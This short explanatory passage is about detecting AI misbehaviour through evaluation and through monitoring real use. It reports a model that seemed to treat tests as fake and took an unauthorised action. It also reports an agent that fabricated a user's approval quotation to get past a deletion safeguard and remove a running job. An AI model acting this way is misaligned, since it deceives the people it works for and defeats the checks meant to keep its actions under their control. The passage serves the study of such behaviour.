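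A model that suspects it is being tested can look safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave better than it otherwise would. But when Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1, it also found cases where the model seemed to treat its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action that it might have avoided in a real setting.

Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem, because the model has less reason to suspect that the work is fake. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a case that resembles the Replit incident. A safeguard required the user's explicit approval before an agent could delete a running job to free up computing power. The agent fabricated a quotation in which the user approved the deletion.

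Anthropic found behaviour of this general kind in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs. Even at one in 10,000, by the Rule of Three, a user would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and she might not recognise it. Anthropic found it because it searched the records of many people's work.
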